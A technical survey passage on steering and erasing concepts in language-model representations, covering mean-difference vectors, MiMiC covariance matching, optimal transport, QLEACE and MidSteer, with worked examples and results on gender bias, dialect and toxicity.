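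Adding a vector $u$ of length 1 to a representation changes the score by $u^{\top}\beta$. If $\beta$ were known, the best $u$ would point along it. Since it is unknown, EleutherAI uses the direction with the best worst case over all scores that satisfy the assumption, which is $\delta/\lVert\delta\rVert$. This direction raises every such score. For any other direction $u$, some $\beta$ has a positive product with $\delta$ and a negative one with $u$. Under cross-entropy, a score with these weights has a lower loss than the constant predictor if the weights are small enough, so it satisfies the assumption, but adding $u$ lowers it.

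Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction that best separates the classes, is an alternative to $\delta$. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives it as the inverse of the within-class scatter matrix multiplied by the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example it points along $(2, -1)$. Suppose the model's own score is a small multiple of $x_1 + 3x_2$, which identifies the class correctly about 61% of the time. Moving one unit along $(1, 0)$ raises $x_1 + 3x_2$ by 1, while moving the same distance along $(2, -1)$ lowers it by 0.45.

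The discriminant is also a poor direction for steering toward the target class. A shift of length 1.79 along it gives the source mean the same discriminant score as the target mean. This is shorter than the 2 units needed along $\delta$, but it moves the source mean to $(-0.6, 0.8)$ instead of the target mean, $(-1, 0)$. A direction can therefore be good for detecting a class without pointing from the source mean to the target mean.

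EleutherAI's result guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. Scores with tiny weights also satisfy the assumption, so the worst-case increase can be arbitrarily close to zero. The result can also be empty for hinge loss, which EleutherAI includes among the monotonic losses. In the unbalanced hinge-loss example given earlier, no linear score beats the constant even though the means differ, so there are no scores to take the worst case over. Cross-entropy does not have this problem. The result also depends on the model reading the concept linearly from the layer being edited, and it does not account for side effects.

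### Comparisons with other steering directions

Im and Li arrive at the mean difference from another starting point. They work with pairs of examples, such as the same multiple-choice question ending once in the answer that shows a behaviour and once in the answer that does not. Let $D$ be the difference between the two representations in a pair. They seek the vector $v$ that brings each negative example as close as possible to its own partner, and the mean squared error splits in the same way as the cost in Proposition 4.1:

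$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D - v\rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbb{E}[D] - v\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D - \mathbb{E}[D]\rVert^2.$$

The best $v$ is the average difference, which equals the difference between the class means. The second term is the error that no single vector can remove, and it is large when the differences vary widely from pair to pair.

To test the theory, Im and Li steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours, including refusing requests and accepting correction. They compared the mean difference with the weights of a trained classifier and with two directions from principal component analysis (PCA). They measured accuracy as the share of questions on which the model picked the intended answer, and the mean difference scored highest for all seven behaviours. For accepting correction it reached 90%, against 82% for the classifier's weights and at most 68%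 for the PCA directions. For claims of self-awareness the figures were 80%, 36% and 32%. PCA did badly because the direction in which the examples vary most can be almost perpendicular to the one that separates the classes. The margins are clear, but they come from one model and questions with two possible answers.

The error term in Im and Li's formula fits what *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found on 36 datasets with Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the classes were better separated along the mean difference. The thesis also compared seven wordings of the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well, so the mean difference from a given dataset is probably one of many usable directions.

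*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured the mean difference for 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between its length and how strongly the steered model expressed the behaviour. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the thesis. Two classes can overlap heavily even when their means are far apart, if each class is widely spread. The length of the mean difference also doesn't show whether the individual pairs differ in the same direction.

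### When the mean difference includes the topic

EleutherAI's assumption is so weak that it also includes scores nobody wants to change. If most of the toxic examples in a dataset are about football, a score for football predicts the toxicity label better than a constant. It therefore has a positive product with $\delta$, so subtracting $\delta$ moves the text away from football as well as toxicity.

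Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how a skewed mix of topics in the training data affects steering. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. One training set had a natural mix of topics, and another drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The steering vector was the concept's mean minus the average of all class means, which for two classes is half the mean difference. It scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed data, where its cosine similarity with the topic direction was 0.849 (1 would mean the same direction). Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, which strongly suggests that the topic caused the drop.

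A developer rarely knows which topic direction to remove. Xenos and colleagues instead look for directions in which the target concept's representations vary more than those of the other concepts, and they project the steering vector onto the leading directions. This requires labels for several concepts but not for topics. On the skewed data their method scored 0.543, 12% below its score on the balanced data.

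In their main comparison, this method outscored every other steering method in all 12 combinations of three language models and four kinds of task. On AxBench it scored 75% to 151% higher than the plain mean difference, though a simple instruction in the prompt scored higher still. The plain mean difference also scored lower than a PCA direction in several settings. On personality traits with Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the mean difference scored 75.2 out of 100 and the PCA direction scored 79.6. This PCA direction came from the target class alone, so the result does not directly contradict Im and Li's, but it shows that their ranking depends on the task and the methods compared.

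Language models did most of the scoring in these tests, but 23 human raters who judged 296 of the AxBench texts ranked the methods in the same order. Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (*Who Moved My Z Boson?*, 2026) point out that there is no rigorous ground truth for how much a property of a text or image has changed, so most work on steering relies on classifiers or similarity scores.

*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar, though much smaller, result for images. It steered an image generator towards a single dog breed, the kuvasz. When the direction was the breed's mean minus the overall mean, a classifier recognised the breed in 6.2% of the images, compared with 30.5% for a direction learned by a more elaborate method. Many of the images made with the mean difference showed a dog standing in profile. The vector may have picked up a common pose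 along with the breed, but one breed is too little evidence to be sure.

Removing such associations from the steering vector conflicts with mean matching. If $P$ is the projection that Xenos and colleagues apply, moving the source class by $-P\delta$ still leaves a difference of $(I - P)\,\delta$ between its mean and the target's. In the football example this difference is intentional, because the steered text should still be about football. However, a linear classifier can then use the topic to guess which texts were originally toxic.

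## Matching covariances as well as means, and how both steering functions performed

Adding the mean difference shifts the source class without changing its covariance. If toxic text varies more than harmless text in some direction, it still does after the shift, and a classifier that responds to spread can tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues therefore derived a second steering function that also matches the source class's covariance to the target's. They tested both functions on biographies, tweets and generated text.

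### The map that matches both moments

As before, class 1 is the source, class 0 is the target, and only source inputs change. Let $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$ be the covariance matrices within the two classes, both of full rank. Proposition 4.2 of Singh and colleagues gives the affine edit that makes the means and covariances equal with the smallest mean squared change:

$$s(x) = \mu_0 + A(x - \mu_1), \qquad A = \Sigma_1^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,\Sigma_0\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_1^{-1/2}.$$

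They call the method MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals".

The three factors of $A$ act from right to left. The first, $\Sigma_1^{-1/2}$, whitens the centred source data. The middle factor gives the whitened data the covariance $\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_0\Sigma_1^{1/2}$. The last factor, $\Sigma_1^{-1/2}$ again, cancels the $\Sigma_1^{1/2}$ on either side and leaves $\Sigma_0$.

It would be simpler to whiten the data and then multiply by $\Sigma_0^{1/2}$. This also produces the right covariance, but it usually rotates the cloud as well as stretching it, so points move further than they need to. In fact, every matrix of the form $\Sigma_0^{1/2} R\,\Sigma_1^{-1/2}$ works, where $R$ is any rotation or reflection. To find the cheapest, write $y = s(x)$ for the edited representation. Since the constraints fix its mean and covariance, the mean squared change to a source input is

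$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - x\rVert^2 = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0 - 2\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(y, x),$$

where the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so that $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1$ is the total variance of the source class. Only the last term depends on the choice of edit. The best edit therefore keeps each output as strongly correlated with its input as the constraints allow, and among the matrices above, this is the one that is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues. That matrix is $A$.

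Suppose the class means are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ as in the earlier example, but the source now varies more than the target along the first coordinate:

$$\Sigma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The map halves each source point's distance from its class mean along the first coordinate. A source point at $(5, 0)$ is two standard deviations above its class mean. MiMiC moves it to $(1, 0)$, which is two standard deviations above the target mean. Adding the mean difference would move it to $(3, 0)$, which is four standard deviations above the target mean.

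Halving the spread adds $(0.5 - 1)^2 \times 4 = 1$ to the mean squared change. The shift between the means adds 4, so the total for a source input is 5. Replacing 0.5 with $-0.5$ in $A$ would also satisfy the constraints, but it would flip the cloud and add 9 instead of 1.

The proof in Singh and colleagues' appendix ends with the remark that the constraints alone determine the solution, so the objective is irrelevant. The flipped map is a counterexample to this remark, although the formula in the proposition is correct. Anyone who implements the method by solving only for equal covariances could get a map that scrambles the source class.

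### Optimal transport, with and without normal distributions

Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while minimizing the average squared distance that points move. For two normal distributions, the optimal map is MiMiC. An affine map keeps a normal distribution normal, so matching the mean and covariance makes the source distribution identical to the target.

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, split the optimal cost into the squared distance between the means and a term for the covariances, the squared Bures distance:

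$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0 - 2\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\,\Sigma_0\,\Sigma_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

In the small case this is $5 + 2 - 2 \times 3 = 1$. If the covariances are equal, it is zero and $A$ is the identity matrix, so the map just adds the mean difference. Steering by the mean difference is therefore optimal transport between normal distributions with the same covariance. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) also makes this point.

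Real representations are not normally distributed, but two guarantees hold without that assumption. One is that no map, linear or nonlinear, can give the source class the target's mean and covariance with a smaller mean squared change than MiMiC. Quirke and Belrose (2025) state this as a lemma in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, taking it from earlier work on transport distances. It holds because the two covariance matrices limit how strongly any map's output can covary with its input, and MiMiC reaches that limit.

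The other guarantee concerns classifiers and comes from Quirke and Belrose's extension of the theorem in *LEACE* from linear predictors to polynomial ones. A quadratic predictor can use squares and products of coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. Its average output over a class depends only on the class's mean and covariance, so if these are equal across classes, the average output is too. By Jensen's inequality, the predictor then cannot achieve a lower convex loss than the best constant predictor. For cross-entropy loss, the converse also holds, so if no quadratic predictor beats the best constant, the classes have equal means and covariances.

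The distributions may still differ. Suppose the target class follows a standard normal distribution and the source class takes only the values 3 and 7, equally often. MiMiC maps these to $-1$ and $1$, which gives the source class the target's mean and variance. A classifier can recognise nearly every source input by checking whether the value is exactly $-1$ or $1$.

### Bias by neighbours

In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg pointed out that word vectors can still cluster by gender after a debiasing method has hidden gender from simple tests. Singh and colleagues turn this observation into a number, the expected bias by neighbours. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two independent draws from the source class and $y$ a draw from the target class. Then

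$$\mathcal{B} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - x'\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - y\rVert^2\,\Big|.$$

If $\mathcal{B}$ is zero, source inputs are on average as far from each other as from target inputs.

The expected squared distance between any two independent vectors is the squared distance between their means plus their total variances. Two source inputs are therefore $2\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1$ apart on average, while a source input and a target input are $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0$ apart. Subtracting gives

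$$\mathcal{B} = \big|\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1 - \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0 - \lVert\delta\rVert^2\big|.$$

Matching the means removes $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ and leaves $|\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_1 - \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_0|$, the difference between the traces of the two covariance matrices. Matching the covariances as well makes the traces equal, so $\mathcal{B} = 0$ for any distribution. *SAKE* (2025), which uses the same map to edit facts stored in a language model, cites this as one of the map's advantages.

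Oddly, matching the means in the small case raises the measure $\mathcal{B}$ from $|5 - 2 - 4| = 1$ to 3, because the wide spread of the source class had been partly offsetting the gap between the means. After that edit, the average squared distance is 10 among source inputs, 7 between source and target inputs, and 4 among target inputs, so only the target inputs cluster. After MiMiC, all three averages are 4.

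Equal average distances are also a weaker property than the name suggests, because a point's nearest neighbours may still share its class. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and measure the nearest neighbours separately.

### Erasing differences in covariance

MiMiC is a form of steering because it moves one class onto the other. The corresponding form of erasure is Quirke and Belrose's quadratic LEACE (QLEACE), which moves every class to a common mean and covariance.

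The common mean is the overall mean, as in oracle erasure. The cheapest common covariance $S$ is that of the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average squared transport distance to all the classes. If $P_j$ is the share of class $j$, it is the matrix that satisfies

$$S = \sum_j P_j\,\big(S^{1/2}\,\Sigma_j\,S^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}.$$

Because $S$ appears on both sides of the equation, finding it requires repeated substitution. The MiMiC formula then maps each class to the barycentre.

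*Multi-Source Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Graph Learning* (2026) derives a simple solution to the equation for covariance matrices that have the same axes. Along each axis, the barycentre's standard deviation is the average of the classes' standard deviations. In the small case with equally common classes, the standard deviations along the first coordinate are 2 and 1, so the barycentre's is 1.5. QLEACE gives both classes this standard deviation by multiplying the source class's deviations from its mean by 0.75 and the target class's by 1.5.

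For two classes, the mean squared changes made by erasure and steering have the same ratio as when only the means must match. Let $D$ be the transport distance between the normal distributions with the two classes' means and covariances, and let $p$ be the prevalence of the source class. Steering makes a mean squared change of $pD^2$. Erasure can move both classes to a distribution between the two, which reduces the change to $p(1-p)D^2$. In the small case, $D^2$ is 5 and $p$ is 1/2, so the change is 2.5 for steering and 1.25 for erasure.

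The two outputs also carry the same information for a linear model. If $A$ is the MiMiC matrix, QLEACE multiplies deviations in the source class by $pI + (1-p)A$ and deviations in the target class by $(1-p)I + pA^{-1}$. The second matrix times $A$ equals the first, so applying QLEACE's target-class map to every MiMiC output gives QLEACE's output for both classes. This map is invertible, so a linear model retrained without a penalty on large weights does equally well on either version of the data.

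QLEACE needs the label of every input it edits, which can have serious side effects. Quirke and Belrose applied it to image datasets in order to hide what each picture showed, then trained neural networks to recognise the pictures anyway. They measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which is higher when a network needs more examples to reach a low loss. The results for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, with normalised pixels, were as follows:

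| Network | Unedited images | LEACE | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

QLEACE made learning much harder than LEACE did for the two older designs. But ConvNeXt, a modern image network, learned far more easily from QLEACE-edited images than from the originals. In the main experiments, which used unnormalised pixels, both ConvNeXt and Swin networks learned slowly at first. After about 16 passes through the data, their loss dropped sharply and ended up lower than on unedited images.

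Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring and attribute it to the limits on pixel values. All original images lie inside the same box, because no pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white. QLEACE applies a different linear map to each class, so each class's box ends up with a different shape, and a flexible network can learn to recognise these shapes.

A label-free variant avoids this by applying the same map to all images. It runs LEACE and then removes the directions in which the classes' covariances differ most, much like the covariance step of fair PCA. But it hid less than QLEACE, and most networks in the main experiments learned more easily after it than after LEACE alone. Quirke and Belrose advise caution with all their quadratic methods and consider LEACE more reliable.

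MiMiC also applies different maps to different classes, so it can leave the same kind of traces when it uses true labels. In their experiments, Singh and colleagues instead predicted the label from the representation itself. An edit based on these predictions cannot add information the representation lacked, but it may still make existing information easier to find.

### Gender and occupation in the biographies

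For the biographies, Singh and colleagues used one vector per text from the last layer of three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, and reduced the Llama vectors to 768 numbers with PCA. They steered male biographies towards female ones. After each edit, they trained a new logistic regression to predict which of 28 occupations the person had. They compared steering with LEACE and with a post-processing method by Xian and colleagues, which is also based on optimal transport and did not converge for Llama 2. The TPR gap is the root mean square across occupations:

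| Model | Edit | TPR gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 0.155 | 79.9% |
| | LEACE | 0.137 | 79.7% |
| | Post-processing | 0.146 | 74.2% |
| | Mean matching | 0.141 | 79.7% |
| | Mean and covariance matching | 0.093 | 78.5% |
| GPT-2 | None | 0.168 | 67.6% |
| | LEACE | 0.093 | 67.0% |
| | Post-processing | 0.112 | 62.7% |
| | Mean matching | 0.094 | 67.0% |
| | Mean and covariance matching | 0.070 | 66.0% |
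| Llama 2 7B | None | 0.143 | 78.6% |
| | LEACE | 0.133 | 79.5% |
| | Mean matching | 0.139 | 79.7% |
| | Mean and covariance matching | 0.085 | 78.3% |

LEACE and mean matching perform almost identically. Their gaps differ by at most 0.006 and their accuracies by at most 0.2 percentage points, although LEACE erases gender from every biography and mean matching moves only those it classifies as male. This is good evidence that results for a retrained linear classifier depend on whether the means are equal, not on the value they share.

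The agreement between the two methods is more informative for GPT-2, where both reduced the gap by about 44%, than for BERT and Llama 2. On those models, both reduced it by only 3% to 12%, so the methods agree partly because neither had much effect. Singh and colleagues do not explain why GPT-2 is different. They also report no error bars, so the remaining differences between the methods may be noise.

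Matching the covariances as well reduced the TPR gap by about 40% on BERT and Llama 2 and by 58% on GPT-2, and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Matching the means equalises only the average scores that a linear classifier gives men and women. The TPR gap depends on how many people score high enough for the classifier to choose their occupation, and that number also depends on the spread of the scores, which covariance matching equalises. This is only a partial explanation, since the edit matches men and women overall and not within each occupation.

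The comparison has no erasure method that matches covariances, so the table alone cannot show whether the improvement comes from steering or from matching covariances. Algebraically, however, QLEACE with the same predicted labels would produce an invertible affine transformation of MiMiC's output, so the new logistic regression would give the same results, apart from the effect of any penalty on large weights. The improvement should therefore come from matching covariances.

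The neighbour test used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. Before the edit, biographies in the Llama 2 representation were visibly more similar to others of the same gender. Once the means and covariances matched, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender. Matching the means alone was less effective. Singh and colleagues treat 52% as chance because 52% of the biographies are of men, but the chance rate averaged over men and women is closer to 50%, so a slight tendency to cluster by gender may remain.

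### Dialect and sentiment in tweets

The second experiment varied the bias in the training data on purpose. Singh and colleagues used a collection of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with the sentiment inferred from emojis. Every subset had equal numbers of tweets in each dialect and of each sentiment, but the share of African-American English among the positive tweets ranged from 50% to 95%. They steered the Llama 2 representations of Standard American English towards those of African-American English and trained a logistic regression to predict the sentiment. Three of the ten subsets in their appendix show the pattern:

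| African-American English among positive tweets | TPR gap: no edit | TPR gap: means | TPR gap: both | Accuracy: no edit | Accuracy: means | Accuracy: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| 75% | 0.108 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 87.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 90.7% | 64.7% | 64.7% |

Without an edit, the gap tripled as the data became more biased. Both steering functions kept it much lower, but their gaps were still largest in the most biased subset, so the claim that steering completely removes the dependence on the bias is too strong. Unlike with the biographies, matching covariances as well as means did not help. Mean matching alone had the smaller gap in seven of the ten subsets.

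The main text calls the effect on accuracy moderate, which fits the balanced subset but not the biased ones. It reports a fall from 75.9% to 75.1% in the balanced subset and to 63.5% in the most biased one. The appendix gives different figures, but both sets show a large loss in the biased data.

This is probably because the mean difference between the dialects also contains sentiment. In the most biased subset, 95% of the tweets in one dialect are positive, compared with 5% in the other, so moving one dialect's mean onto the other's removes most of the average difference between positive and negative tweets. Matching the covariances cannot restore that difference. A developer with such data would do better to estimate the means from a subset in which dialect and sentiment are unrelated.

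### Toxicity in text from GPT-2

To reduce toxicity, Singh and colleagues fitted both functions on online comments with human toxicity ratings. At each generation step, they steered GPT-2 Large's last-layer representation if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic mean. The model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts.

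The next table includes a variant that steers every representation. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower values suggest more fluent output. The WikiText column shows how well the steered model itself predicts encyclopedia articles, which are rarely toxic.

| Edit | Representations edited | Expected maximum toxicity | Share of toxic continuations | Perplexity of output | Perplexity on WikiText |
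|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Means | Closer to toxic mean | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Means and covariances | Closer to toxic mean | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Means | All | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Means and covariances | All | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

Among the selective edits, covariance matching lowered toxicity further than mean matching but made the output less fluent. Adding the mean difference to every representation gave almost the same toxicity as selective covariance matching, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger intervention rather than from matching the covariances.

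Applying the covariance map to all representations gave the lowest expected maximum toxicity of any method in the paper, but it more than doubled perplexity on WikiText. The map corrects the spread of toxic representations, and there is no reason to expect it to suit the rest. In the small case, it would reduce the target class's variance along the first coordinate from 1, the correct value, to 0.25.

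Several established methods did better than the selective edits. DExperts, which adjusts the model's output using one language model trained on toxic text and another trained on non-toxic text, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.21 and a perplexity of 27.2. Goodtriever and UDDIA had toxicities of 0.22 and 0.24, with similar perplexities. Further training on non-toxic text (DAPT) achieved 0.27 with a perplexity of 30.3, about the same as covariance matching. Singh and colleagues note that their edits need neither fine-tuning nor gradients during generation, while the baselines need one or the other. They suspect that steering was less effective because they fitted it on the ends of complete sentences but applied it in the middle of unfinished ones.

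The experiment has no erasure condition, so it does not test Singh and colleagues' argument that erasing toxicity could make the output more toxic. LEACE and mean matching gave nearly equal results on the biographies, but that does not settle the question either, because the classifier was retrained in that test. Here GPT-2's output layer stays fixed, so it matters where the class means end up.

### Later tests of moment matching and transport

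Covariance matching has done less well on newer models. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, compared MiMiC with the mean difference on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also included Linear-AcT, a simpler transport method. The truthfulness score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones:

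| Model | Measure | No steering | Mean difference | MiMiC | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | Toxicity | 0.255 | 0.076 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| | Truthfulness | 29.1% | 37.9% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Toxicity | 0.207 | 0.167 | 0.192 | 0.189 |
| | Truthfulness | 36.9% | 63.2% | 41.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Toxicity | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 0.199 |
| | Truthfulness | 43.0% | 61.0% | 52.8% | 51.0% |
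| Qwen2.5-7B | Toxicity | 0.194 | 0.119 | 0.176 | 0.181 |
| | Truthfulness | 64.8% | 67.7% | 62.5% | 67.0% |

MiMiC did worse than the mean difference on both measures for all four models, the opposite of the order Singh and colleagues found. On Falcon, the mean difference achieved its low toxicity by ruining the text, raising perplexity from the unsteered model's 15.4 to 75.6. But on Mistral and Llama, its perplexity was within 1.1 points of the unsteered model's, so damage to the text does not explain its advantage there. On helpfulness, MiMiC did better than the mean difference on Llama and worse on Mistral.

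The two comparisons differ in ways that could explain the reversal. Dalili and colleagues steer every generated token, including those that need no correction, but MiMiC's guarantee applies only when it edits the source class alone. Steering strength may also matter, because MiMiC stops at the target's mean and covariance, while a developer can multiply the mean difference by any number and move past the target.

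Another possible reason is that covariance matrices are hard to estimate. For a representation with 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, compared with 4,096 for the mean. Abdullaev and colleagues drop covariances from the practical version of their method partly because large, noisy matrices make the computation unstable.

Linear-AcT avoids the full matrix by treating each coordinate separately. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes, it averages each text's activations over its tokens, then sorts the source and target values of each coordinate and pairs them in order. It fits a line that predicts the target value from the source value. This line moves the source mean onto the target mean. Its slope is the target's standard deviation divided by the source's if the two distributions have the same shape, and smaller otherwise. In the small case, the covariance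 matrices are diagonal, so Linear-AcT would give the same map as MiMiC. In general, it ignores correlations between coordinates.

Linear-AcT's results are also uneven. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reproduced it on AxBench, where scores range from 0 to 2, using 72 pairs of examples per concept. On the smaller of two Gemma 2 models, it scored 0.144 when it edited one layer and 0.187 when it edited all of them, but on the larger model, editing all layers lowered the score. In the comparison by Xenos and colleagues, Linear-AcT came close to their method in several settings, but it needed edits at many layers while theirs used one. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compared it with Mean-AcT, which only shifts the means. On Gemma-2-2B, the toxicity score was 0.50 for Mean-AcT and 0.92 for Linear-AcT, with overlapping error ranges,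 so adjusting the spread brought no visible benefit.

Other recent methods also rely on transport but use more local structure than a single covariance matrix can describe. Dalili and colleagues' method moves each representation towards nearby desired examples and away from nearby undesired ones, with weights from a transport plan between the two sets. It had the highest truthfulness score on all four models and the lowest toxicity on three. It differs from MiMiC in several other ways, such as weakening the edit for representations that already look like the desired ones, so the comparison does not isolate the value of transport.

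Abdullaev and colleagues divide the source and target examples into clusters, match the clusters by optimal transport, and shift each input by a weighted average of the differences between matched cluster means. They report fewer toxic continuations than with earlier steering methods and no loss of fluency. With a single cluster, their method is the plain mean difference. With several clusters, it shifts different parts of the source class in different directions. It still moves the overall source mean to the overall target mean, as the single vector does, if each source input belongs to exactly one cluster and the transport plan uses every cluster in proportion to its size.

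## MidSteer: steering by projection and reflection as forms of LEACE

Conditional steering needs a label, or a guess at one, for every input. Many practitioners instead remove each input's own component along the mean difference. Gaintseva and colleagues identify this edit as a special case of LEACE. They also show that subtracting the component twice, which is a reflection, solves a related problem, and they derive MidSteer, a single affine map that moves one concept towards another.

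### When plain projection is LEACE

Let $s = \delta / \lVert\delta\rVert$ be the mean difference scaled to length 1. Plain projection is the map $x - (s^{\top}x)\,s$. For two classes, LEACE is

$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

If the overall mean $\mu$ is zero and the total covariance $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, both drop out:

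$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}x}{\delta^{\top}\delta} = x - (s^{\top}x)\,s.$$

For such data, plain projection is therefore the affine eraser with the smallest mean squared change. This also holds under the weaker conditions that $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ and $\mu$ is perpendicular to $\delta$, because $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ is then a multiple of $\delta$ and the scalar factor cancels.

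The two-dimensional example fails the covariance condition because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, so plain projection gives a mean squared change of 2, compared with 1.75 for LEACE.

A non-zero mean can be a bigger problem. Adding 3 to the first coordinate of every point puts the class means at $(4, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$. Plain projection still sets $x_1$ to zero, which removes the shared 3 along with the difference between the classes, and the mean squared change rises from 2 to 11. LEACE subtracts $\mu$ before it projects, so its mean squared change stays at 1.75. A retrained linear model could adjust its constant term to make up for the missing 3, but a frozen layer would receive inputs unlike those in its training data.

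### Strength, and the reversal of the mean difference

Gaintseva and colleagues multiply the part that LEACE removes by a strength $\beta$:

$$r_\beta(x) = x - \beta\,\delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The fraction equals $1-p$ at the mean of class 1 and $-p$ at the mean of class 0, so the mean difference after the edit is

$$\delta - \beta(1-p)\,\delta - \beta p\,\delta = (1-\beta)\,\delta.$$

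A strength of 1 erases the concept, and a strength of 2 changes the mean difference to $-\delta$. Gaintseva and colleagues call the map at strength 2 LEACE-Switch and prove that it has the smallest mean squared change of any affine map that reverses the sign of the covariance between representation and label. With standardised data, it is the reflection $x - 2(s^{\top}x)\,s$, which plain steering uses to switch a concept to its opposite.

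In the original two-dimensional example, LEACE-Switch sends $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(x_2 - x_1,\, x_2)$, while plain reflection sends it to $(-x_1,\, x_2)$. Both swap the class means, but plain reflection also makes the positive correlation between the coordinates negative. LEACE-Switch preserves the overall mean and covariance of any dataset because in whitened coordinates it is a mirror reflection, which leaves the identity covariance matrix unchanged.

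The difference affects a frozen model's predictions. If the classes are normally distributed, the classifier that checks whether $2x_1 - x_2$ is positive correctly identifies 88% of class 0 before any edit. It assigns the same share of class 1 to class 0 after LEACE-Switch, but only 78% after plain reflection.

LEACE-Switch swaps the two class means exactly only if the classes are equally common. In general, it moves the class 1 mean to $\mu - (1-p)\,\delta$, while the original class 0 mean is $\mu - p\,\delta$. If 5% of the inputs belong to class 1, the class 1 mean overshoots the original class 0 mean by $0.9\,\delta$. Adding $(1-2p)\,\delta$ to every output would correct this but would also shift the overall mean.

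LEACE-Switch reverses the difference between the class means instead of removing it, so the means still don't match. A linear classifier that identified class 1 by its high scores can now identify it by its low ones. LEACE-Switch also removes no information, because applying it twice returns the original data.

Every strength other than 1 gives an invertible map. At $\beta = 0.9$, the edit leaves only a tenth of the mean difference, but it also shrinks the score $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)$ to a tenth for every input, so a new classifier can multiply its weights by ten and do as well as before. Partial erasure can change what a frozen layer computes, but it makes the concept harder for a new linear probe to detect only if large weights are penalized.

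### The MidSteer constraint

LEACE-Switch assumes that every input belongs to one of the two classes. This assumption fails when a developer wants an image generator to draw motorcycles instead of horses, because most images show neither. LEACE-Switch would also turn motorcycles into horses, which the developer probably doesn't want.

MidSteer therefore uses two labels, $z_s$ for the source concept and $z_t$ for the target. Among the affine maps that satisfy

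$$\operatorname{Cov}(Ax + b,\, z_s) = \operatorname{Cov}(x,\, z_t),$$

it is the one with the smallest mean squared change. After the edit, the representation varies with the source label as it used to vary with the target label. Write $c_s$ and $c_t$ for the original covariances of $x$ with the two labels. For a single pair of concepts, the closed form is

$$m(x) = x + (c_t - c_s)\,\frac{c_s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{c_s^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c_s}.$$

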